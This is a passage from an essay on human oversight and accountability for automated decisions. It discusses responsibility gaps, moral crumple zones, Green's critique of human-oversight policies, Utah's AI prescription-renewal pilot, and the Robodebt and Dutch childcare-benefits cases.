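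Another justification is that people have an interest in taking part and giving reasons. Huq finds little support in US law for a right to participate personally for its own sake, since even criminal defendants usually act through lawyers. The more persuasive argument is that a person may have information the system lacks, as Catherine Taylor did when the automated background check wrongly flagged her. Huq replies that human discretion often adds more errors than it removes. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and some studies found larger racial disparities. Many laws also specify in advance which facts matter, so a claimant's unusual reason would not count. If the system lacks a relevant fact, Huq would rather improve the system than give each person a hearing.

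These replies do not fully deal with Taylor's case. She wanted a false record corrected, not an exception to the rule. Improving the system would help the next applicant but would not give her the housing assistance she had lost. Criminal courts accept some wrongful convictions, but they also let convicted people appeal. Huq considers limiting appeals to people the system narrowly refused. That would save money, but a system that uses the wrong person's record may refuse someone by a wide margin.

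A third justification is that the state should perhaps always act on reasons and treat people as individuals, whatever the person wants. Huq points out that the state often acts lawfully without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that designers build reasons into a system before it is used. On individual treatment, Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is elsewhere, believes it is blue now because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it from looking at the screen. If the screen turns out to be another colour, the owner was merely unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with the friend's eyesight. Huq accepts that evidence like the friend's matters when the state punishes people, because punishment deters them only if it depends on what they do. Such evidence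 matters less for predictions, which are most of what governments use machine learning for.

Benefit claims mainly concern present facts, such as whether a claimant can walk 200 metres, rather than predictions. If a system refuses her claim because people with similar records can usually walk that far, she can fairly ask for a decision based on evidence about herself. But a system could read her neurologist's report as well as a caseworker could, so this is an argument for better evidence and not necessarily for a human judge.

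Finally, Huq considers the effects of human involvement on society. It might slow the state's use of force, limit the power of institutions that own large systems, or allow the law to develop from case to case. Huq accepts some of these concerns but doubts that an individual right is a good way to address them. Asking for a caseworker does not noticeably increase a claimant's power relative to the state.

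Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human. In statistics, a system is calibrated if its probabilities match the facts, so that 70 per cent of the claimants it rates at 70 per cent qualify. Calibration in this sense would not be enough, because half of the agency's claimants qualify, and a system that gave each of them a 50 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Huq uses the term more broadly to mean that the system should not rely on flawed training data, should meet the standards of its industry, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq would keep machines out of decisions with nothing measurable to predict and decisions that need moral judgement.

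Enforcing the right would be difficult. A claimant may be able to prove that she cannot walk 200 metres, but she can hardly prove from her own file that the system learned from bad data. She would need error rates for people like her, which only the agency or an auditor could produce. Appeals, which Kaminski and Urban recommend, could supply some of this evidence, so Huq's proposal may depend on them.

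### Better machines or a new human right

The law professor Cary Coglianese supports Huq in The Regulatory Review, arguing that many people would prefer an automated government service to an overloaded office that treats them coldly or keeps them waiting for years. One piece of evidence is eBay's automated tool for settling disputes, whose users are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never have a dispute. But frequent customers are also more likely to have a dispute, so the comparison does not show that the tool made them loyal. Coglianese expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions where those are better, which is close to what Lobel already proposes.

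The international lawyer Yuval Shany is more favourable to a right to a human, and argues in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023) that it is becoming a human right. As a human right, it would belong to everyone and oblige states to protect people from companies as well as officials. Shany points to laws in Europe and China and to an African Union treaty that came into force in 2023. Lawmakers have defended the right with familiar human rights arguments about arbitrary power, discrimination, participation and dignity.

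Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, calls this analysis mostly descriptive. It shows how lawmakers have justified the right, while Huq asks whether the justifications are good, so both could be correct. Countries also agree less than they appear to. Shany acknowledges that the right is sometimes a ban, sometimes an opt-out and sometimes an appeal. The Council of Europe's revised data protection convention, for example, protects a person from significant automated decisions made without "having his or her views taken into consideration". Using a language model to consider a claimant's account might satisfy that wording, although many supporters of a right to a human would say that it didn't serve the right's purpose.

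In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl considers the purposes of the right, from accuracy to dignity, and reaches a harsher verdict: it "has failed on all counts". This verdict applies to a general right to have a person in the loop. Adams-Prassl still wants people involved, but before, after and above the loop. At the benefits agency, disabled people could help choose what evidence the system considers, and managers could watch for a sudden rise in refusals. But if the system has already refused a woman who qualifies, only a step after the decision, such as an appeal, can get her the money.

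## Accountability: a person who answers for the decision

A claimant who was wrongly refused can get her money through a successful appeal, but she may also want somebody to explain the mistake and to face consequences if the explanation is poor. People have long doubted that a machine could do this. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which stated that "a computer can never be held accountable" and that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. But a railway company answers for its automatic signals, and a benefits agency might answer for its system in the same way.

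### What accountability is

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, whether formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. The consequences don't have to be imposed, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

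By this definition, an agency that publishes its error rates is transparent but not yet accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine the figures and respond. Consulting disabled people about a system's design may improve the system, but it is not accountability either, because accountability concerns what the agency has already done.

Accountability also differs from causing a mistake, being to blame for it and paying for it. Suppose a hospital clerk sends the agency another patient's records, and the system refuses the woman with multiple sclerosis as a result. The clerk caused the refusal, but if sending the wrong records was a slip that even careful people sometimes make, perhaps nobody is to blame. The agency owes her the missed payments either way, and its head of claims may have to explain to a tribunal why nobody noticed that the records described a man.

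### The argument that nobody is to blame

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems fairly to blame because a machine made the choice. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its standard form:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning system takes its behaviour partly from data and experience, so its makers do not write out in advance what it will do.
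3. Nobody can therefore foresee or control a particular choice that the system makes.
4. The system itself is not something we can sensibly blame.
5. So when it makes a harmful choice, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

With ordinary products, we know whom to blame. If a man burns his house down with a candle, we blame him because he knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so law and morality have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

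In *Killer robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines one that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and argues that no one could fairly be held responsible. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose wrong targets, and they cannot control a machine that makes its own choices. The commander accepted a risk, as she would when firing long-range artillery, but unlike artillery, the weapon picks its own targets. Punishing the weapon would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow believes that war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

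Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. The benefits agency cannot foresee that its system will refuse this particular woman, but it can foresee about 4,000 wrongful refusals a year. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee against any single error. But we blame people for risks even when they could not identify the victims, as with a driver who speeds past a school without knowing which child he might hit. Vallor and Vierkant note in *Find the Gap* (2024) that the most obvious reply to Matthias is that somebody could have decided not to use an unpredictable machine.

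If the agency chose its system carefully, however, and cut errors from 10,000 to 6,000, it would be odd to blame anyone for that choice. This leaves a responsibility gap, but only because nobody behaved badly, as when a careful surgeon loses a patient. It need not leave an accountability gap as well. The agency still owes the claimant her money and an account of what went wrong, and its managers can give that account without having controlled the individual refusal. They can explain why they chose the system, how they tested it and what they did when they learned that it handled her illness badly.

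### Whether the gap is new, and whether it is always bad

Large organisations had this problem before they had learning systems. When a caseworker refuses a claim, other people have written the rules, designed the form and set her workload, and each may have contributed too little to deserve much blame. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can stretch to cover new technology. He points out that people often cannot give adequate reasons for their own decisions, yet we still demand answers from them. We also have ways of dealing with harm done by creatures that cannot answer for themselves, such as dogs that bite.

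Vallor and Vierkant agree that limited knowledge and control are not peculiar to machines, but they think Tigard is too optimistic. In their view, holding people responsible is worthwhile because it makes them more responsible over time, and it works only on people who can be affected by others' anger or grief. Software cannot be affected this way, and the engineers and managers behind it seldom deal with the people it harms. A committee that drafts a paper form seldom deals with the people the form harms either, so the difference is one of degree. But if a system replaces the caseworkers who used to meet claimants, there may be nobody left who both shapes the decision and has to face them. Making managers attend appeal hearings might fix this, but adding a reviewer who sees only files would not.

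Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, obligations conflict and every option wrongs someone, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People can pretend that such a choice is easy, make it themselves and bear the guilt, or hand it to someone else, who then bears the guilt. A machine would not suffer in the same way, so Danaher argues that handing it the choice spares everyone that guilt, provided we don't then look for a person to blame.

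Critics reply that hospital managers who hand the choice to a machine are still responsible for what it does, because they chose to use it. Danaher accepts that they are responsible for the decision to delegate, but does not accept that they must be as responsible as if they had picked the patient themselves. A related worry is that organisations would call a choice tragic to escape blame. In response, Danaher proposes open debate before anyone delegates, and public insurance for people whom the machine harms unexpectedly.

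Danaher's argument covers few of the decisions discussed here. A disability claim is not a tragic choice, because the claimant either meets the conditions or does not, and refusing her wrongly is an error. Deciding how to balance wrongful refusals against wrongful awards comes closer, because any balance harms somebody, but citizens have good reason to want an official to answer for that decision. The argument is strongest for an exhausted doctor at the bedside and much weaker for the committee that wrote the triage rules.

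### What a reviewer can answer for

A person who approves each output can explain her approval and face consequences for it. But if it is fair to hold her responsible only for what she knew and controlled, her approval closes the accountability gap only when four conditions hold.

A person who answers for a decision needs to know the case and the system's weaknesses. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose screen marks other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on a computer's reading of the radar, and Sparrow doubts that we could hold him responsible if the reading were wrong. The person who answers for the decision also needs time to use what she knows and the authority to refuse. A button marked "reject" gives her little real authority if her manager demands a written justification each time she disagrees with the system and none when she agrees.

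The person who answers for a decision needs a real share in making it. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) gives the example of content moderators at social networks. Software chooses which posts they see and removes others without asking them, and the moderators then tick boxes that match company policy. They can answer for the boxes they tick, but not for posts the software never showed them.

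Time is the easiest of these to measure. Suppose a caseworker has 400 minutes a day to sign 200 decisions on disability claims, or two minutes each, but needs 20 minutes to understand a claim. She can read 20 files properly and must sign the other 180 after a glance or without looking. The system is wrong in about 12 of the 200. If she picks her 20 files at random, she will read on average 1.2 of the wrong ones. If she picks them from claims the system flags as uncertain, and a fifth of those are wrong, she will read four of the wrong ones and sign the other eight without studying them.

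If a tribunal asks her about one of those eight, she can explain only that she signed the file without reading it because her manager gave her 200. The manager has to answer for every decision beyond the 20 a day that she can answer for herself.

An agency can give its reviewers enough time, at a price. The table assumes 220 working days a year and the 4,600 appeals from the earlier example:

| What caseworkers check | Minutes for each claim | Caseworkers needed |
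|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 claims, at 200 a day | 2 | 2.3 |
| All 100,000 claims, at 20 a day | 20 | 22.7 |
| The 52,000 proposed refusals | 20 | 11.8 |
| The 4,600 appeals | 60 | 3.1 |

Clyde argues that an organisation with enough reviewers to stand behind every decision as their own would not need the machine. Matthias says much the same about a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. This is too strong as a general rule, because checking a decision can be quicker than making it, and an agency may want the system for its accuracy rather than to save money. But the argument holds where a proper check means doing the work again, as it often does when reading medical evidence.

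Reviewers may show automation bias even when they have enough time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that performance incentives and approval from superiors can make it rational for officials to rely on the system. An employer who creates those incentives shares the blame for errors that reviewers then miss.

### The person nearest the machine

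*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what happens when blame falls on a reviewer who does not meet the conditions. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone, as summarised by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. The operator takes the blame for something she had little control over.

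The best-known case only partly fits this pattern. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver behind the wheel, told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Federal safety investigators found that Vasquez had been watching television on her phone, as Riess and Sottile reported for CNN, and attributed the crash mainly to her failure to watch the road.

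Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The offence would count as a misdemeanour only if she completed the sentence.

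Vasquez could see the road and had the authority to brake, so it was fair to blame her for looking at a phone. But the investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the inattention that sets in when a machine rarely needs help. Uber compensated members of Herzberg's family through a settlement. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company, and Vasquez was the one punished. Her guilt did not make Uber's managers any less responsible, yet they never had to justify in criminal court how they had set up the job.

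The caseworker with 200 files is a clearer example than Vasquez. She may concentrate all day and still sign eight wrong decisions, because the agency has designed a job that nobody could do.

### Whether naming someone improves decisions

Reviewers who know they will have to answer for a decision might take more care, so accountability might also improve accuracy. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 105 licensed physicians in China, of whom 96 passed the attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases from a medical licensing exam. After giving a first answer, they saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could change their diagnosis. The researchers told each group something different about how responsibility was divided between doctors and the AI's developers.

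One group read that doctors bore full responsibility, and another that the two sides shared it equally. A third, "dynamic" group got a reminder about responsibility at the points where doctor and AI disagreed. Liu and Wu also compared the doctors' confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, with how often they were right. A smaller gap is better:

| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
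|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminder at disagreements | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference. They may have already assumed it, since doctors usually are. The doctors who shared responsibility equally were much worse at judging when they were right. They also made more mistakes than the group given no statement about responsibility, although that difference could be due to chance. The timely reminder led to about one extra correct diagnosis in every eight cases.

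With 24 doctors in each group, the size of these effects is uncertain. No real patient could suffer and no doctor risked a lawsuit, so the experiment tested the effect of a statement about responsibility rather than of actual responsibility. Liu and Wu suggest that doctors who shared responsibility left more of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure this. They also do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so the results cannot show whether doctors with the reminder did better than the AI would have alone.

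The result still counts against the idea that putting a doctor's name on a hospital's decisions is enough to improve them. Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool or Teammate?*, argue that a physician's responsibility cannot be delegated to an algorithm, and that accountability should govern how AI enters medical training. They discuss protecting time for trainees to practise without AI, which bears on the knowledge condition, because a doctor who has never learned to diagnose unaided can do little more than repeat the system's reasons.

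### When a name makes a decision more answerable

A named reviewer makes a decision more accountable when she has studied the case, could have refused to approve it without penalty, and can explain the reasons that decided it to a body entitled to question her. Any consequences she faces should match her part in the decision. A caseworker who ignored a neurologist's letter might face discipline, for example, but one who missed it in a two-minute check should not.

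The reviewer's name protects the agency when the questions stop with her. A tribunal that learns about the two-minute review should be able to call the manager who set the target and the official who bought the system. If it can, even an overworked reviewer's signature is useful, because the tribunal knows whom to question first. Otherwise, the agency may be less accountable than it would be with no reviewer, since without her signature the claimant's lawyer would have to ask who was in charge.

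Accountability is therefore a weak reason for compulsory review in the benefits agency. A senior official can answer for the system, and a named caseworker can spend an hour on each appeal and answer for the result. With 23 caseworkers, the agency could also give every claimant someone able to explain the decision in her case before it took effect, which would help people who never appeal. But unless the extra time made the caseworkers much more accurate, some claimants would get that explanation from a caseworker who had wrongly overruled the system's award.

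## Institutional accountability in place of a person in each case

If a senior official can answer for the benefits agency's system, the agency may not need a caseworker behind each decision. Under institutional accountability, the organisation that uses a system answers for every decision the system makes. The organisation must test the system, disclose the system's mistakes, compensate people the system harms and stop using it if it performs badly. Caseworkers can still hear appeals, but nobody has to approve a decision before it takes effect.

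### Green's argument against human oversight

The most thorough argument for moving in this direction comes from Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 insist that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". The argument has six steps:

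1. These policies let governments use risky systems on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. People cannot reliably catch a system's errors, correct its biases or make up for its rigidity.
3. The condition therefore leaves most of the risks in place.
4. It still reassures lawmakers and the public, so governments adopt systems that they ought to have rejected.
5. It also moves blame from the leaders who chose the system to the official who operates it.
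6. Governments should therefore stop treating human oversight as the main safeguard, and ask whether they should use the system at all.

Green supports step 2 by examining each kind of policy. An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign them. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were, and judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. Policies that demand "meaningful" oversight usually call for reviewers to understand the system, but in experiments, explanations sometimes made people trust a system's advice more even when it was wrong.

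For step 5, Green describes the arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the first known arrest in the United States caused by a faulty facial recognition match. The companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A tool that is usually wrong might still supply useful leads, but only if investigators treat its matches with great suspicion, and step 2 is a reason to doubt that they will.

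Step 2 is a generalisation with exceptions. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of a system's errors, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairing people with a system helps where the people are better than the system. Step 4 has less evidence. Green shows that officials defend controversial systems by pointing to human oversight, but not that they would have given up the systems without it. Green adds that even perfect reviewers could not fix a system with an unjust purpose and would make it easier to defend.

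### Justification before use

Green does not propose simply removing the reviewers. Instead, an agency would have to justify a system in writing before using it. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how far the system can be trusted, which means that it has passed open tests of accuracy and fairness that are strict enough for the stakes:

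| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy system** | The system decides, alone or nearly so | People decide, with the system's help if studies show a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy system** | People decide, with the system's help if studies show a benefit | People decide alone |

If the agency wants people to oversee the system, it must also produce evidence that they can. It could test the arrangement with members of the public, then with its own staff, and track overrides after launch. Until it has that evidence, everyone should assume that the oversight does not work.

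The agency would then publish its justification and could not use the system until the public or an elected body approved it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get city council approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

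In a benefit claim, deciding whether someone can walk 200 metres takes little discretion, but deciding whether she could reasonably be expected to work takes more. Green assumes that only people can exercise discretion, because algorithms follow predetermined rules. Language models have weakened that assumption since 2022, because they can consider circumstances that no rule mentions.

The proposal is also stricter with machines than with people. People decide by default in three of the four cells, and the agency never has to show that they decide well. In the running case, each year of waiting for approval adds 4,000 wrong decisions, so a fair procedure would require the same evidence about the caseworkers. Public approval can go wrong too, as it did with Flint's pipe-finding tool, and voters might approve a harsh system if it affected only people they disliked.

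### Audits and liability

Once a system is running, auditors can look for the errors that appeals miss. Suppose an independent panel rechecks 1,000 randomly chosen claims each year. About 100 will come from the tenth of claimants with rare illnesses. If the system gets 24 per cent of their claims wrong, the panel's estimate will usually fall between about 16 and 32 per cent, far above the 4 per cent for everyone else. But if an illness affects only 200 claimants a year, the sample will include about two of them, so the auditors would need to check extra claims from people with that illness. The agency should publish wrongful refusals and wrongful awards separately, because otherwise it could use a fall in wrongful awards to hide a rise in wrongful refusals.

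Liability gives the organisation a financial reason to care about the results. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person must show that somebody was careless. Under strict liability, whoever runs the system pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were, so it suits cases in which nobody is to blame.

But strict liability works poorly if few people claim. Suppose each wrongful refusal does $10,000 of harm on top of the missed payments. The system's 4,000 wrongful refusals would do $40 million of harm a year, but if only a fifth of the victims claimed, the agency would pay $8 million. An improvement that cost $10 million a year and halved the wrongful refusals would prevent $20 million of harm but save the agency only $4 million in compensation. If a share *p* of victims claim, each payment would have to be 1/*p* times the harm, here $50,000, for the agency to bear the full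 cost. Alternatively, the law could require the agency to find and pay everyone affected by an error that an audit uncovers, whether or not they complain.

### Licences for medical AI

A regulator can also require a licence and withdraw it. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in JAMA in spring 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose licensing medical AI somewhat as states license doctors. The proposal covers AI that makes decisions about care "without per-case clinician review" (quoted in Hodges (2026), *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*). Wachter and Emanuel agree on this proposal, though they have since disagreed about whether supervised AI harms patients.

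Bergman explained the steps in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI must first score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It then works under supervision, as a junior doctor does, while clinicians review a set number of its cases. If it does well, it gets a licence for particular tasks in a particular setting, which might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe. The licence lasts a year or two, and monitoring continues throughout.

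A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would issue the licences. The clinic or hospital would also have duties, such as testing the AI on its own patients. Bergman cites a widely sold program for detecting sepsis, whose maker's good results did not guarantee that it would work well elsewhere.

The exams would probably exclude few current language models, so most of the protection would come from the supervised period and the monitoring. Withdrawing an AI's licence is also harder than withdrawing a doctor's. Bergman's example of a suitable place for licensed AI is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. If the regulator withdrew the licence there, patients might have nobody to see, so the regulator might tolerate poor results. The threat of withdrawal would be more credible if each clinic had to keep a backup, such as a contract with doctors who could see patients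 by video.

Lifeboat Foundation's *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* excerpts a journal editorial on an earlier licensing proposal. The editorial warns that regulators would still need to settle who is responsible and find enough expertise. GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI health companies are also lobbying for a national licence, which would spare them separate approval in each state.

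### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is already trying something similar. In January 2026 the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed provider had already written. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law did not allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The programme covers 190 common medicines and excludes controlled drugs. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, after which the AI works alone and the company checks a random 10 per cent of renewals.

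A clean record over 250 cases is only limited evidence that serious errors are rare. If a share *p* of renewals are seriously wrong, the chance of seeing none in 250 is (1 − *p*)^250, which is 5 per cent when *p* is 1.2 per cent. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 clean cases, so the random checks matter more than the initial review. Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2 per cent of the time, but if doctors approve nearly all routine renewals, a program that approved everything would match them nearly as often.

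Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, and one of its founders told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk". The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not yet settled whether the company takes on the same responsibility. Under the Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, the state can immediately remove a company that breaks its agreement, but is not responsible for any losses.

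The state's medical board learned of the agreement only after the launch. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the programme's immediate suspension, arguing that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment. The state's AI office refused, replying that the programme was a controlled test and that a doctor was still reviewing every refill (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It published updates on the programme, but Green would have wanted the public debate before the launch. By October the experiment included three more companies, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

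### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a well-documented example of a government removing human checks and failing to notice the damage. It aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits by comparing the earnings people had reported to the Department of Human Services with those employers had reported to the tax office. By law, benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a total for a longer period, so the system spread the total evenly. If a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits, the system treated her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight and billed her for benefits she was entitled to.

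When the department compared these records in the past, it picked about 20,000 suspicious cases a year, and a compliance officer would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the Royal Commission's account of what changed. The tax office's figure now stood unless the person disproved it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) reports that the Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" at this stage. A whistleblower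 said that officers could not check the system's results against evidence people had already sent in, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

Compliance officers doing their old job would have caught many of the false debts. That is a strong argument against replacing people with a worse system, but it does not show that a more accurate system needs a person in each case. The false debts also count against trusting institutions to police themselves. Before the full launch, the department's pilot suggested that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would lead to debts based on averaging, which were probably inaccurate.

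Several institutions could have stopped the scheme:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Government lawyers | In 2014 they advised that averaging might not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. |
| Ombudsman | Officials misled his office in 2017, and his report did not question whether averaging was lawful. Ministers then cited it as proof that the scheme was legal. |
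| Tribunal | Members overturned debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings, which nobody published. |
| Outside solicitors | Their draft advice in 2018 found averaging unlawful. Officials never had it finalised. |
| Federal Court | The department recalculated one woman's debt in the hope of ending her case. A second case led to a ruling against averaging in late 2019. |

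The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion.

Before the court cases, most of these bodies relied on information that the departments controlled. The tribunal found the flaw, but only the department knew how many rulings had identified it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended measures including publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, creating a body to audit them, publishing important tribunal rulings and legally requiring officials to help the Ombudsman. These measures resemble Green's, but an agency willing to mislead the Cabinet might also mislead the public in its written justification. Publishing the algorithm is safer, because anyone who has worked irregular hours could have seen what was wrong with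 averaging.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

In the Netherlands officials remained involved, and the outcome was just as bad. The tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit and sent those with the highest scores to staff for review. The model treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk, and staff were not told why it had chosen a family. Officials applied the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could force parents to repay a whole year's benefit. Tens of thousands of families were affected, and many fell deeply into debt.

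The highest administrative court upheld the strict approach until 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the following month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the March 2021 election and led the next government too.

A reviewer who understood the scores might have questioned the use of citizenship. But she could not have changed the repayment rule, which would have ruined families even if she had selected them herself. Although the Australian scheme removed people from individual cases and the Dutch one kept them, in both countries the people who set the rules went years without having to defend them.

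### What an organisation can and cannot answer for

A woman whose claim a benefits agency has wrongly refused wants to know why, and hearing that its system decides 94 per cent of claims correctly does not tell her. Robodebt letters did not explain how the system had calculated the debt, so people could hardly dispute it. An agency that gives proper reasons and allows appeals can answer her question even if no caseworker approved the refusal. But it cannot tell her that a person considered her claim before refusing it, and if that matters for its own sake, something is lost when institutional accountability replaces a person in each case.

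Organisations can also spread blame so widely that nobody suffers consequences. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government said that former ministers bore ultimate responsibility for Robodebt. The Royal Commission had referred six people for investigation, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cleared him and three others of corrupt conduct. It found that Morrison had relied on his department's advice and that the proposal was one of 51 in his budget submission. It also found that two former officials had acted corruptly, one by misleading another department and the other by misleading the Ombudsman, but there was not enough admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution.

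Most of what went wrong was bad administration, which is not a crime. An agency could narrow this gap by naming in advance the official who must sign the justification for a system, publish its error rates and explain them to parliament. The Royal Commission also recommended allowing disciplinary findings against former heads of agencies, who could otherwise avoid them by retiring.

Fines may not be a strong enough deterrent. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022, but a fine on a government body largely moves public money from one account to another. A company may treat fines as a running cost, particularly if the law limits what it can owe. The Cicero Institute (2026), an American think tank, has drafted a state law that would require AI health providers to carry malpractice insurance. But *Unleashing Clinical AI* also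 describes a cap on damages for pain and similar losses when companies follow the rules of a trial scheme. Such a cap may encourage companies to enter the market but leaves injured patients to bear part of the cost. Suspending a system is harder to absorb than a fine, and it may be the only penalty that managers at a public agency feel.

Green doubts that appeals can make up for the lack of a person in each case, because appeals put the burden on people already harmed and because reviewers often override systems wrongly. The second objection is weaker against appeals than against compulsory review, but the first is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone. Audits can find people who were wrongly refused and never complained, though appeals can uncover mistakes that auditors did not think to look for.

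Robodebt shows that appeal rulings need a formal connection to the agency's general practice. An agency could be required to publish every successful appeal with its reasons. If the tribunal overturned ten refusals on the same ground, the agency would have to stop refusing claims on that ground or challenge the rulings in a higher court. An outside body would have to count the rulings, because the Australian department ignored its own requirement to refer significant rulings for a possible appeal.

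## Legitimacy: the right to decide for others

Legitimacy is the right to decide for others. Someone can make a correct decision without having that right. The Australian department had no lawful power to bill people based on averaged income, and would have had none even if averaging had usually produced the right figure. People can also believe that someone has the right to decide when she does not.

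### Correct, entitled and accepted

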